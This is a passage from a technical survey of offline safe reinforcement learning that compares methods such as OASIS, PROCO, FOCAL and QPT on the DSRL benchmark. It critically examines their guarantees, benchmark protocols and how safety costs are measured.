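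In theory, TREBI removes every run over the budget and gives more weight to the remaining runs that earn more reward. The limit therefore applies to each run rather than to the average. The method requires at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the recorded behaviour to be within budget, where ε now limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data. With ε = 3, that fraction is about 5%.

Removing high-cost runs creates the same problem as before, because the runs that remain may only have been lucky. If every recorded trip took the fast route and a tenth of them cost 400, removing that tenth requires a divergence of only 0.11. The remaining plans all have zero cost, but the fast route's actual average cost is still 40. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their reformulation is exact only for deterministic systems.

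They also tested TREBI on a real advertising platform for ten days, after training on 1.9 billion bids. The constraint was a minimum return on investment that each advertiser set. TREBI violated it in 14.7% of cases, compared with 18.7% to 22.9% for four other methods. Two of these, BCQ-Lag and CPQ, had been trained only for the average budget, which put them at a disadvantage. The other two were value-based methods that could adapt:

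- BCORLE gives λ to the policy as an input and searches for the value that suits the requested budget. It had violations in 18.7% of cases.
- BCQ-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state and imposes a large penalty when it falls below zero. It had violations in 21.5% of cases.

With a budget of 25, searching over λ may find only the delivery robot's slow route, because no value of λ reliably produces a mixture of the robot's two routes.

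*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) also takes the budget as an input. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions by estimating values only from recorded ones. A separate model converts the critic's discounted cost into an undiscounted total, which can be compared with a budget for the whole episode. This addresses the mismatch that makes QPT's test too lenient, but the conversion is an estimate because one discounted value can correspond to several totals. For example, an immediate cost of 8.7 has the same discounted value as the 200 small costs that add up to 20. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo et al., 2025) instead models how the distribution of states and actions changes with the budget, and uses this model to regularise both the critics and the policy.

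A simpler approach is to train several policies with different trade-offs and switch between them. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the program looks at the action each policy would take in the current state and picks the one with the highest expected future reward among those that satisfy the cost constraint. A new budget changes only this selection, not the policies. The method was safe on more of the 38 tasks than the methods it was compared with. In the later QPT experiments, with a budget of 10, it exceeded the budget on 13 of the 38. Like QPT, it depends on cost estimates that may be too low.

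### Requests outside the recorded range

When Liu and colleagues set the budget above the highest cost in the data, CDT's actual cost levelled off. A simpler imitation policy that took only the state and the budget as inputs did worse. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and its reward fell on others. Levelling off is a reasonable response to a loose budget, because the policy only leaves some of it unused.

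A budget below the lowest recorded cost is more dangerous. If the recorded costs are 10, 20, 35 and 40, the policy has no run to imitate when the requested budget is 5. Relabelling does not help, because it only creates requests between the lowest and highest recorded costs. α_F is zero in the bound of Bai and colleagues, and the limit is infinite. TREBI's condition on the share of safe runs also fails. The network still outputs an action, with no indication that the request is outside its training data. A cost critic might show that no action fits the budget, but only if its estimates are accurate.

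A designer can guard against the simplest case by counting the recorded runs within the requested budget before deployment, but the remaining budget can still fall outside the data later in an episode. For example, many recorded runs may stay within a budget of 10 violations, but after nine violations the robot may reach a state from which every recorded run had at least three more, when its remaining budget is only 1.

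## Generating the data that the dataset lacks

A policy cannot imitate runs that nobody recorded, even if it takes the safety budget as an input. Some researchers therefore add missing runs, violations or cost labels to the dataset before training. These additions can draw on the existing records, on further knowledge of the task, or on the assumptions of the model that generates them. How far a designer can trust the resulting policy depends largely on which source was used.

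### Reweighting the runs that exist

The simplest change is to use some records more often than others in training. Yao and colleagues gave every step of a run a weight proportional to

exp(α₁R² + α₂(C − κ)²),

where R and C are the run's total reward and cost, and both constants are 1. As printed, the formula also favours runs with costs far above the budget. A minus sign before the second term would favour runs near it.

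Reweighting cannot supply the safe and rewarding runs that a "tempting" dataset lacks. In the market example, each of the two trips earned 7 at a cost of 20, although their two cost-free legs together would earn 10. If the program gives the first trip a weight of p and the second 1 − p, then clones them, the average reward is still 7 and the average cost is still 20, whatever p is.

Weighting single steps could pick out the two cost-free legs, but it can also produce policies that far exceed the budget. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) weighted recorded steps by a safety advantage on nine tasks. Even with weights calculated from the true costs, the policies reached costs of 235 and 169 on two running tasks with a budget of 20. Cloning whole runs that were within budget worked on eight of the nine tasks. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding a hazard usually takes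 several coordinated steps, and that weighting each step separately breaks up the manoeuvre. Such weighting does not always fail, since FISOR also weights single actions and met its cost limits.

### Generating safe and rewarding runs

OASIS, the method of Yao and colleagues, creates new records in six steps:

1. Cut the recorded runs into sequences of 32 states, and add up the reward and cost of each sequence.
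2. Train a diffusion model to produce such sequences, given their two totals. Hide the totals a quarter of the time, so that the model also learns to work without them.
3. Take a real recorded state as the start, request a suitable cost and reward, and generate the states that follow.
4. Infer the action between each pair of consecutive states with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network trained on recorded moves.
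5. Label each step with learned models of reward and cost.
6. Train BCQ-Lag, which combines closeness to the data with a cost multiplier, on the generated records.

In step 3, the model removes noise in 20 rounds. In each round it makes one prediction with the requested totals and one without them, then exaggerates the difference. If the predictions are 0.6 and 0.5, it uses 0.5 + 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.7. This strengthens the effect of the request but can push samples away from realistic behaviour. In step 6, the paper's equation for the penalised objective prints the reward R where the cost C is meant, so as written the multiplier would penalise reward.

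In the market example, the generator might join the two cost-free legs into one trip. The records contained both legs, so the trip would add only the connection between them. Whether a generator finds such connections depends on its design. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) argues that generating only forwards or only backwards preserves the original connections between recorded trajectories. Its method starts from a shared intermediate state, such as the market, and generates both a past and a future. OASIS generates forwards from a fixed start and relies on BCQ-Lag's critics to link sequences longer than 32 steps.

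The generator can also produce impossible moves. If a generated sequence takes the robot across the unrecorded yard, the inverse dynamics model still returns an action, even if no action could cause that move. The cost model then labels the yard by extrapolating from roads. BCQ-Lag avoids actions that are missing from its data, but this action is now in its data, so that protection no longer applies.

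Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can exceed the budget:

J_C(π) − κ ≤ 2c_max / (1 − γ) · ( e_gen + √(ε_inv/2) + √(ε_reg/2) ).

Here e_gen combines the terms for the generator's error and grows with the mismatch between the generated states and those the best feasible policy would visit. ε_inv is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred actions and that policy's actions, and ε_reg is the divergence between the learned policy and the generated data. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an ε_inv of only 0.01 allows an excess of 14.

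A designer could estimate ε_reg on the generated states. The other two terms compare the generated data with the best feasible policy, which is unknown, so no one can calculate the bound in practice. The proof assumes that some requested cost and reward will make the generator match that policy closely, but it doesn't show how to find them. The proof also reuses the unproved step about state distributions that failed in the earlier example of a wrong turn.

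### What OASIS achieved

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on the six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with tempting data described earlier, which have a budget of 20. The table gives average normalised reward and cost for OASIS and two of the eight methods they compared it with.

| Task | OASIS reward | OASIS cost | CDT reward | CDT cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
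| CarRun | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| DroneRun | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 7.56 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DroneCircle | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Only OASIS had an average cost within the budget on all six tasks, but it was not always the best safe choice. In CarRun, it earned a reward of 0.85, while CDT earned 0.96 and two other safe methods earned 0.90 and 0.88. In DroneRun, OASIS earned only 0.13. FISOR was safe on five tasks and earned no more than OASIS on any of them, which is unsurprising because it is designed for zero violations instead of a budget of 20.

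The best evidence for the generated data comes from training the same learner on different datasets. BCQ-Lag exceeded the budget on all six tasks when trained on the original records, and on five when trained on data from a conditional variational autoencoder, which produced much the same records whatever totals the researchers requested. On BallCircle, OASIS also produced a good policy from a generated dataset less than 2% as large as the original.

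Some policies were unsafe even though the average costs were within budget. The standard deviations were 0.59 on CarCircle and 0.54 on DroneRun, so at least one of the three runs on each task must have been over budget. Costs also depended on the number of denoising rounds. With 10, 20 and 40 rounds, the normalised cost on BallRun was 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00, while the reward hardly changed. On BallCircle, the cost was 0.72, 0.45 and 0.99. Yao and colleagues call these results robust because every average was within budget, but without trial runs a designer could not tell which setting left a comfortable margin.

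### Generating violations

Logs from careful operators may contain no violations for a cost critic to learn from, and a generator trained on such logs would only produce more records with zero cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* therefore introduces PROCO, a method that brings in outside knowledge as a written description of what is unsafe.

A language model first turns the description into a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. PROCO prompts the model to be cautious and to count states close to danger as unsafe. It then checks that the program flags every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples, if there are any, and between 10% and 30% of the safe records.

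In one task, a robot had to push a box past hazards and pillars, and the task description defined coming within 0.3 m of a hazard as unsafe. OpenAI's o4-mini first wrote a rule that flagged hazards within 0.3 m and pillars within 0.45 m, which marked only 2% of the safe records as unsafe. After feedback, o4-mini widened the distances to 0.6 m and 0.75 m, which marked 40%, and then settled on 0.45 m and 0.6 m. For a walking robot with a speed limit, a rule with a 5% margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe examples. It missed the other two because the log recorded the speed only at the end of each step, and the robot could exceed the limit during the step. The final version used a 15% margin.

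PROCO also trains several models of the system's dynamics on the log. Starting from recorded states, it adds some noise to the current policy's actions and predicts the next state. If any of the five best models predicts an unsafe state, PROCO labels the result as a violation. It keeps only the generated sequences that contain violations and trains the violation values Q_h and V_h on them and the relabelled log. The policy and the reward critic still train only on recorded transitions, because rewards fell considerably when they also trained on the generated data.

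Generated data can add violations that the log lacks, as in the example of the car approaching a wall. Suppose the log shows the car 4 m away at speed 3, then 1 m away at speed 2, where a supervisor stopped it. Neither state is a violation. The dynamics model predicts that the next step would take the car 1 m past the wall, even with full braking, so the state at 1 m gets a positive violation value. Bootstrapping then carries this value back to the state at 4 m.

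Here the description identified the wall as dangerous, and the dynamics model predicted that the car would keep moving. If the description had left out the wall, simulation would not have revealed the danger. The prediction is also least certain near the boundary, because the model learned only from driving that stayed on the safe side of it.

The paper proves that PROCO identifies every infeasible state if the true next state is always among the models' predictions, every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and γ is high enough. The researchers accept that the first condition rarely holds. They therefore predicted only one step ahead in their main experiments and used the cautious labels to bring the edge of the danger zone closer to the recorded states. Predicting further ahead reduced safety on navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

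PROCO was tested on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with every unsafe record removed from the training data. A cost of up to 10 per episode counted as safe. The table shows three methods with and without PROCO.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO | Average normalised cost, alone | Average normalised cost, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
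| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 |
| Policy switching | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 |
| Latent safety constraints | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 |

Plain cloning of the same records had an average normalised cost of 4.44, so copying only safe steps was far from safe.

The fall in FISOR's reward from 0.50 to 0.14 overstates how much reward must be given up for safety, because the policies that earned 0.50 were unsafe. But 0.14 is still low. FISOR with PROCO earned 0.17 or less on 14 of the 17 tasks, so many of these policies stayed safe but achieved little.

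The experiments also kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the language model's program, so the main result does not cover a dataset with no unsafe examples. In the closest test to that case, which gave the language model no feedback, FISOR with PROCO was safe on only 8 tasks, with an average normalised cost of 1.45. That test also removed the feedback from safe examples, so it does not isolate the value of the 100 unsafe ones.

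The generated violations were much less useful to methods that do not learn a feasible region. They raised the number of safe tasks from 1 to 4 for CPQ and from 1 to 2 for BCQ-Lag, and left COptiDICE at 1. When the researchers restored all the recorded violations, adding PROCO to FISOR still lowered the cost but also reduced the reward.

### Inferring costs from sparse feedback

Some logs contain many violations but no cost for each step. For example, a safety monitor may stop an episode at the first violation and record only one label for the whole episode. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread this label over the steps that led up to it. They train a network to predict the episode's final label from the steps so far. The cost of each step is the change in the prediction, and the last step also receives whatever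 remains of the label.

Suppose an episode ends in a violation after four steps, and the predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each step's cost is the change in the prediction, which gives 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3. The last step also receives the remaining 0.1, so the costs add up to 1, like the original label. Spreading the cost this way gives the cost critic a signal before the final step, though it adds no information about what is unsafe.

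Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading the label leaves the set of feasible policies unchanged, because each episode's total cost stays the same. The result holds only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the original label has a discounted cost of 0.73 from the start of the episode, while the spread costs add up to 0.80, so the same budget becomes slightly stricter.

In tests on highway driving and a robot arm near a forbidden zone, the method cut violations to roughly a fifth. For each method, the researchers tried five budgets and reported the policy with the fewest violations, which requires knowing how often each policy fails. They found no statistically significant loss of reward, but with so few training runs the test could easily have missed one. They note that the inferred costs reflect statistical association, not cause. If most accidents happen after a car joins a busy road, the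 prediction jumps when the car joins, whether or not joining was the mistake.

People can also judge short clips. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use pairs of clips with a label for which one performs the task better and a yes-or-no safety label for each. Their method, PreSa, does not learn a reward or cost model. It gives each clip the score

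Σₜ γᵗ β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ),

where π_ref is a policy cloned from the data and β sets the scale. The score is high if the new policy is more likely than π_ref to take the clip's actions. Training raises the scores of preferred clips, subject to a constraint that the scores must also separate safe clips from unsafe ones with an average probability of at least δ.

The researchers generated 10,000 pairs of labels per task from the benchmark's true rewards and costs. On the 17 tasks they report in detail, PreSa's average cost exceeded the limit on 3. CDT exceeded it on 12 when trained after first learning reward and cost models, and on 10 when trained with the true rewards and costs. With the true values, however, CDT's reward was more than twice PreSa's on the ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In a smaller test with real human feedback, evaluators judged PreSa's driving safe in 87%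 of cases at an intersection and 83% in U-turns.

The threshold δ controls caution but is not a safety budget. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the normalised cost from 1.94 to 0.09 on one task and from 2.21 to 0.72 on another, so the designer would need trial runs to choose it. Gong and colleagues also prove that the separation of safe and unsafe clips carries over to new clips from the same source. This does not support their conclusion that the policy will remain safe in use, because a new policy's own behaviour is a different source of clips.

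Sometimes the only safety information is a small set of bad examples, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) combines such a set with many unlabelled runs that earned high rewards but had varying costs. It trains a cost model to give the bad runs higher total costs than the unlabelled ones. The policy then clones the unlabelled runs while a cost critic, trained on the inferred costs, penalises dangerous actions. On six tasks, the policy's costs were close to those of CDT trained with the true rewards and costs. Results worsened as the number of bad runs fell from 50 to 5, because fewer kinds of bad behaviour remained. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost function from similar data by multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items rather than a single item.

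Comparisons of this kind show which runs are worse, but not by how much. Multiplying every inferred cost by ten would leave the order of the runs unchanged, so a budget of 25 collisions has no equivalent on this scale. In the method of Burnwal and colleagues, the final training objective no longer includes the budget. The penalty grows when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones, which makes the policy safer only relative to the data. The method also has no reward labels, and assumes that most of the unlabelled runs performed the task well.

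### Selecting runs with a certificate

Haroon and Fleming restore the link to the budget by asking for 200 yes-or-no judgements of whether a whole run exceeded it. Their program first learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips. It averages the score over each run, selects the runs above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them. It uses the 200 labelled runs, drawn at random from the dataset, to test the selection. In their experiments, a selection passes if the test supports the claim that at most 25% of its runs are unsafe. The test has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate.

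For example, if 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall within the selection, it passes if at most 4 of them are unsafe. With 5 or more, the program does not certify it and instead uses a fallback selection that it marks as uncertified. This guarantee covers only the training data. The cloned policy can still make mistakes of its own, and up to a quarter of the runs it copies may be unsafe.

The program certified its selection on 4 of 15 tasks. The policies were within budget on all 4 of these and on 8 of the 11 uncertified tasks, for a total of 12. Cloning every run that was truly within budget, which requires a label for each run, also succeeded on 12 tasks. The clip comparisons contributed little, since a classifier trained on the 200 labels alone succeeded on 11. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments did not test the effect of human error.

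Selection can also help other learners. CDT exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks even with its target set to a fifth of the budget, but became safe after retraining on the certified selection. This works only if the log contains enough safe runs and the score can be used to find them. Otherwise, the program certifies nothing, whereas a generator such as OASIS would still produce a full dataset.

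## Benchmark results and how safety is measured

Researchers have tested most of the offline methods described so far on one benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL). Liu and colleagues released it in 2023 with standard versions of the main learning methods, so others could run them on the same data.

### What the benchmark contains

DSRL has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded runs from three simulators.

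| Simulator | Tasks | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 16 navigation tasks and 5 tasks with a speed limit | 51,709 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 tasks in which a ball, car, drone or ant runs down a corridor or around a circle | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 driving tasks, with three levels of road difficulty and three of traffic | 9,000 |

To produce the records, Liu and colleagues trained policies by trial and error with CPO, PID Lagrangian methods and several others, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They kept the policies' actions fairly random to encourage exploration. They then merged the runs and removed some of those with similar total rewards and costs.

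The data therefore cover behaviour from very safe to very unsafe. Few real logs cover this range, because plant operators do not try every level of risk. Liu and colleagues also provide filters that make the data harder to learn from. One keeps only a fraction of the runs, another removes runs in a chosen range of reward and cost, and a noise filter relabels some high-cost runs as safe and highly rewarding.

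The benchmark scores a policy by two numbers:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)  and  normalised cost = C / κ.

R and C are the policy's average undiscounted total reward and cost per episode, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. Adding a small constant to both C and κ prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A normalized reward of 1 matches the most rewarding recorded run. That run may have been far over budget, so a safe policy may be unable to reach 1.

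Liu and colleagues tested each method with budgets of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other simulators. Each score is an average over 180 evaluation episodes, with 20 episodes for each of three random seeds at each of the three budgets.

### The results of 2023

The main results covered 15 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and an appendix gave all 21.

| Method | Reward, 15 tasks | Normalised cost, 15 tasks | Normalised cost, all 21 |
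|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of safe runs | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| CDT | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 1.54 | 2.65 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.40 | 2.06 | 2.70 |
| Cloning of all runs | 0.34 | 2.30 | 3.03 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 | 2.88 | 3.29 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 | 2.79 |

Imitating only the safe runs was the safest method, though it earned little reward. BCQ-Lag and CPQ, which rely on cost critics, had higher costs than imitation of all the data.

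A few tasks dominate these averages. BCQ-Lag's cost was 18.21 on one running task, and excluding that task lowers its average from 2.88 over 15 tasks to 1.78 over 14. Two button-pressing tasks account for nearly half of CPQ's total cost. Adding the six remaining tasks to the averages reverses the order of BCQ-Lag and CPQ.

The averages also don't show how often a method exceeded the cost limit. CDT's average cost over all 21 tasks was only 6% above the limit, but it exceeded the limit on 12 of them. Cloning of safe runs had an average cost of 0.75 but exceeded the limit on four tasks, including a car task where its cost was 3.38.

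The design of a simulator also affects results. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost the same task, driving a car around a circle. CDT's normalised cost was 0.95 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.73 on the easier of the two Safety-Gymnasium versions, even though the budgets there were twice as large. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer episodes and shorter time steps of Safety-Gymnasium make training harder.

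Most methods had higher costs when Liu and colleagues trained them on fewer runs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive, while CDT changed little. In a similar test in 2026, the FOCAL researchers trained FOCAL and FISOR on a quarter of the runs for four tasks. Both methods stayed within budget, but FOCAL's normalised cost on a drone task rose from 0 to 0.53. These tests thin the data evenly, so they provide little evidence of how a method would perform on a log that lacks a whole kind of behaviour.

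To test sensitivity to outliers, Liu and colleagues relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost runs as safe and rewarding. Several methods then performed much worse. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for example, CPQ earned much less reward and incurred a higher safety cost. In a real log, a faulty sensor or a lucky escape could have a similar effect.

### A like-for-like comparison at a budget of 5

Researchers have since moved to tighter budgets, usually one per task. In 2025, Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a budget of 5, three training runs and 20 evaluation episodes per run. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, the 2026 paper that introduced FOCAL, used the same tasks, budget and numbers of runs, so the two sets of results can be compared fairly. Both teams also tested the same four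 older methods, which shows how well results carry over from one team to another. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Method | O3SRL tests: reward | O3SRL tests: cost | O3SRL tests: tasks over budget | FOCAL tests: reward | FOCAL tests: cost | FOCAL tests: tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.61 | 2.07 | 6 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 8.80 | 7 | 0.55 | 7.64 | 7 |
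| CPQ | 0.30 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.32 | 5.28 | 6 |
| FISOR | 0.37 | 0.54 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0 |
| O3SRL | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0 | – | – | – |
| FOCAL | – | – | – | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0 |

On these tasks, the newer methods had an average cost of about a sixth of the budget, compared with about twice the budget for CDT, but their reward was roughly 0.1 lower. They earned more reward than FISOR, which had been the strongest method at tight budgets.

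The results do not show which of the two newer methods is better. Their averages are almost equal, and each did better on some tasks. On one car task, O3SRL earned 0.96 and FOCAL 0.83, but on a drone task O3SRL earned 0.32 and FOCAL 0.58.

The results for the older methods also show how much a count of safe tasks can vary between sets of tests. CPQ's average cost was more than six times as high in one set as in the other. FISOR was safe on all eight tasks in the FOCAL tests but on only six in the O3SRL tests, although both teams used its inventors' code. On one task where a ball runs down a corridor, FISOR's cost was 0.00 in the FOCAL tests and 1.28 in the O3SRL tests, with a standard deviation of 1.70. Even CDT, whose averages agree closely, was over budget on a different group of six tasks in each set of tests.

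### Why "safe on all tasks" can mean different things

Several recent methods had an average cost within budget on every task in their main tests, though those tests differ in almost every respect. One of these methods, LexiSafe (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is designed to put safety before performance. It trains a policy to minimise cost, then adjusts the same network to raise reward while penalising cost.

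| Method | Tasks | Budget | Training runs per task | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 | 5 | 3 | Same for all tasks |
| FOCAL | 26 | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 3 | Same for all tasks |
| QPT | 38 | 10 | 3 | Best evaluation result |
| LexiSafe | 12 | Not stated | 5 | Tuned by hand |

The choice of tasks matters because some are much harder than others. The FOCAL tests left out 12 of the 38 tasks. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the QPT results, FISOR exceeded a budget of 10 on five tasks, by factors of 1.5 to 12.8. All five are among the 12 left out. FOCAL uses the same kind of critics as FISOR, so those tasks would be a hard test for it.

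The same policy can score as safe or unsafe depending on the budget. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20 per episode on a Safety-Gymnasium task. With the 2023 protocol's budgets of 20, 40 and 80, its normalised costs are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.58. With a single budget of 10, its normalised cost is 2.

Some published tables appear to mix the two protocols. On the four button-pressing tasks, the QPT paper's scores for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE are identical to the 2023 averages over budgets of 20, 40 and 80, although its stated budget is 10. Yang and colleagues likewise give the 2023 averages for CPQ, COptiDICE and cloning of safe runs. Those rows are not a fair comparison for a method tested at a different budget.

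The way researchers choose an algorithm's settings can affect its benchmark results. On a hopping task with a budget of 10, BCQ-Lag had a normalised cost of 0.97 and a reward of 0.12 in the QPT tests, compared with 14.96 and 0.81 in the FOCAL tests. Both teams used the same software library, but the QPT researchers' way of choosing configurations may explain the gap.

### What the scores leave out

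A policy can stay within its safety budget and still perform its task badly. On two button-pressing tasks with a car, FOCAL was within budget but had normalised rewards of −0.01 and 0.00, about the same as the least rewarding recorded run. QPT's rewards were even lower, at −0.15 and −0.33. All four results count as successes in a tally of safe tasks.

A single cost also treats different harms alike. In a driving task, the total doesn't show whether a policy crashes occasionally or often drives slightly too fast. Yang and colleagues separated the costs of crashing and speeding in one MetaDrive task. They trained a policy to reduce one cost, then the other, and then to raise reward, and it kept both within their limits. Policies trained on a weighted sum did not, even when a crash counted up to 5,000 times as much as speeding.

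Averaging over training runs can hide an unsafe policy, as it did for O3SRL on a drone task and FOCAL on a car task. A hospital or power station would use only one trained policy, so the chance of getting an unsafe one matters more than the average, and three runs are too few to estimate that chance.

A few dozen episodes without a violation provide little evidence about rare accidents. Suppose three policies each complete 20 episodes without a violation. If the policies are equally safe, the 60 episodes together show with 95% confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about 5% of episodes. For a single policy with 20 episodes, the limit is 14%. If the 250 episodes per task that Yang and colleagues ran were all free of violations, the limit would be 1.2%, again assuming equally safe policies. Showing that fewer than one episode in a thousand has a violation takes about 3,000 episodes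 without one.

The evaluation is also easier than real use because the policy acts in the same, unchanged simulator that produced its data. A real furnace wears after the data is recorded, and its operators may switch to a different coal.

### Choosing settings without a simulator

Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of candidate actions. In benchmark studies, researchers can train a policy with each setting, run each one in the simulator and keep the best. Each policy still learns only from recorded data, but the choice between them depends on new trials. On a real system, the designer would have to run unsafe policies before rejecting them.

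Choosing this way also makes the reported cost too low. Suppose ten settings each produce a policy with a true normalised cost of 1.1, and random evaluation error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each policy has a 31% chance of appearing safe, and if the errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will. The researchers could then report that policy as safe, although every policy they trained was over budget. Evaluating the chosen policy on new episodes would correct this bias.

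The QPT researchers picked the configuration with the highest reward within budget, which favours policies close to the limit. QPT's normalised cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 of the 38 tasks. Using most of the budget is reasonable but leaves little room for evaluation error.

Using the same settings on every task only partly solves the problem, because those settings can still be chosen using benchmark results that a designer with only a log would not have. The FOCAL researchers settled on 16 candidate actions after comparing four different counts on five benchmark tasks. On a hopping robot, going from 1 candidate to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero. On one car task, the cost ranged from 1.36 to 1.63 when FOCAL's random codes were sampled with each of three fixed widths, and was 0.80 with its adjustable width.

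Off-policy evaluation on a held-back part of the log is the obvious substitute for running the policy, but its accuracy depends on the data. In the racing task of Le and colleagues, fitted Q evaluation estimated costs well from a log in which the driver had taken many random actions. In the insulin study of Frost and colleagues, evaluation on averaged logs gave estimates that were far too optimistic.

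Reusing the method's own critic to measure safety is a weak check, because the policy has already chosen actions that this critic rates as safe. On a drone task, for example, FOCAL's critic classified about a quarter of the actions that came before a violation as feasible.

Off-policy evaluation can help reject candidate policies that are clearly over budget, provided the log covers the actions they take. It is much less useful for deciding whether a candidate with an estimated cost of 24 meets a budget of 25. A wide margin and a final test on reserved data help, but neither reveals the cost of an action missing from the log. The published scores of O3SRL, FOCAL and QPT all involve choices based on simulator results, so they do not show how these methods would perform if a designer had to make those choices from the log alone.

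### Evidence from real systems

There is little direct evidence of how these policies perform in use. Most medical studies use only historical data, so their estimates of benefit and harm have the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

TREBI's ten-day test on a real advertising platform showed that violations can remain common outside a simulator. The harm was financial, so the platform could tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

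The coal-fired power plants that deployed DeepThermal face greater dangers, but they used it only to advise operators, who could reject its recommendations. Its efficiency tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes, long enough to detect a change in efficiency but far too short to measure the rate of rare accidents. The most useful safety record for judging the policy itself would be a log of the recommendations that operators rejected and their reasons.
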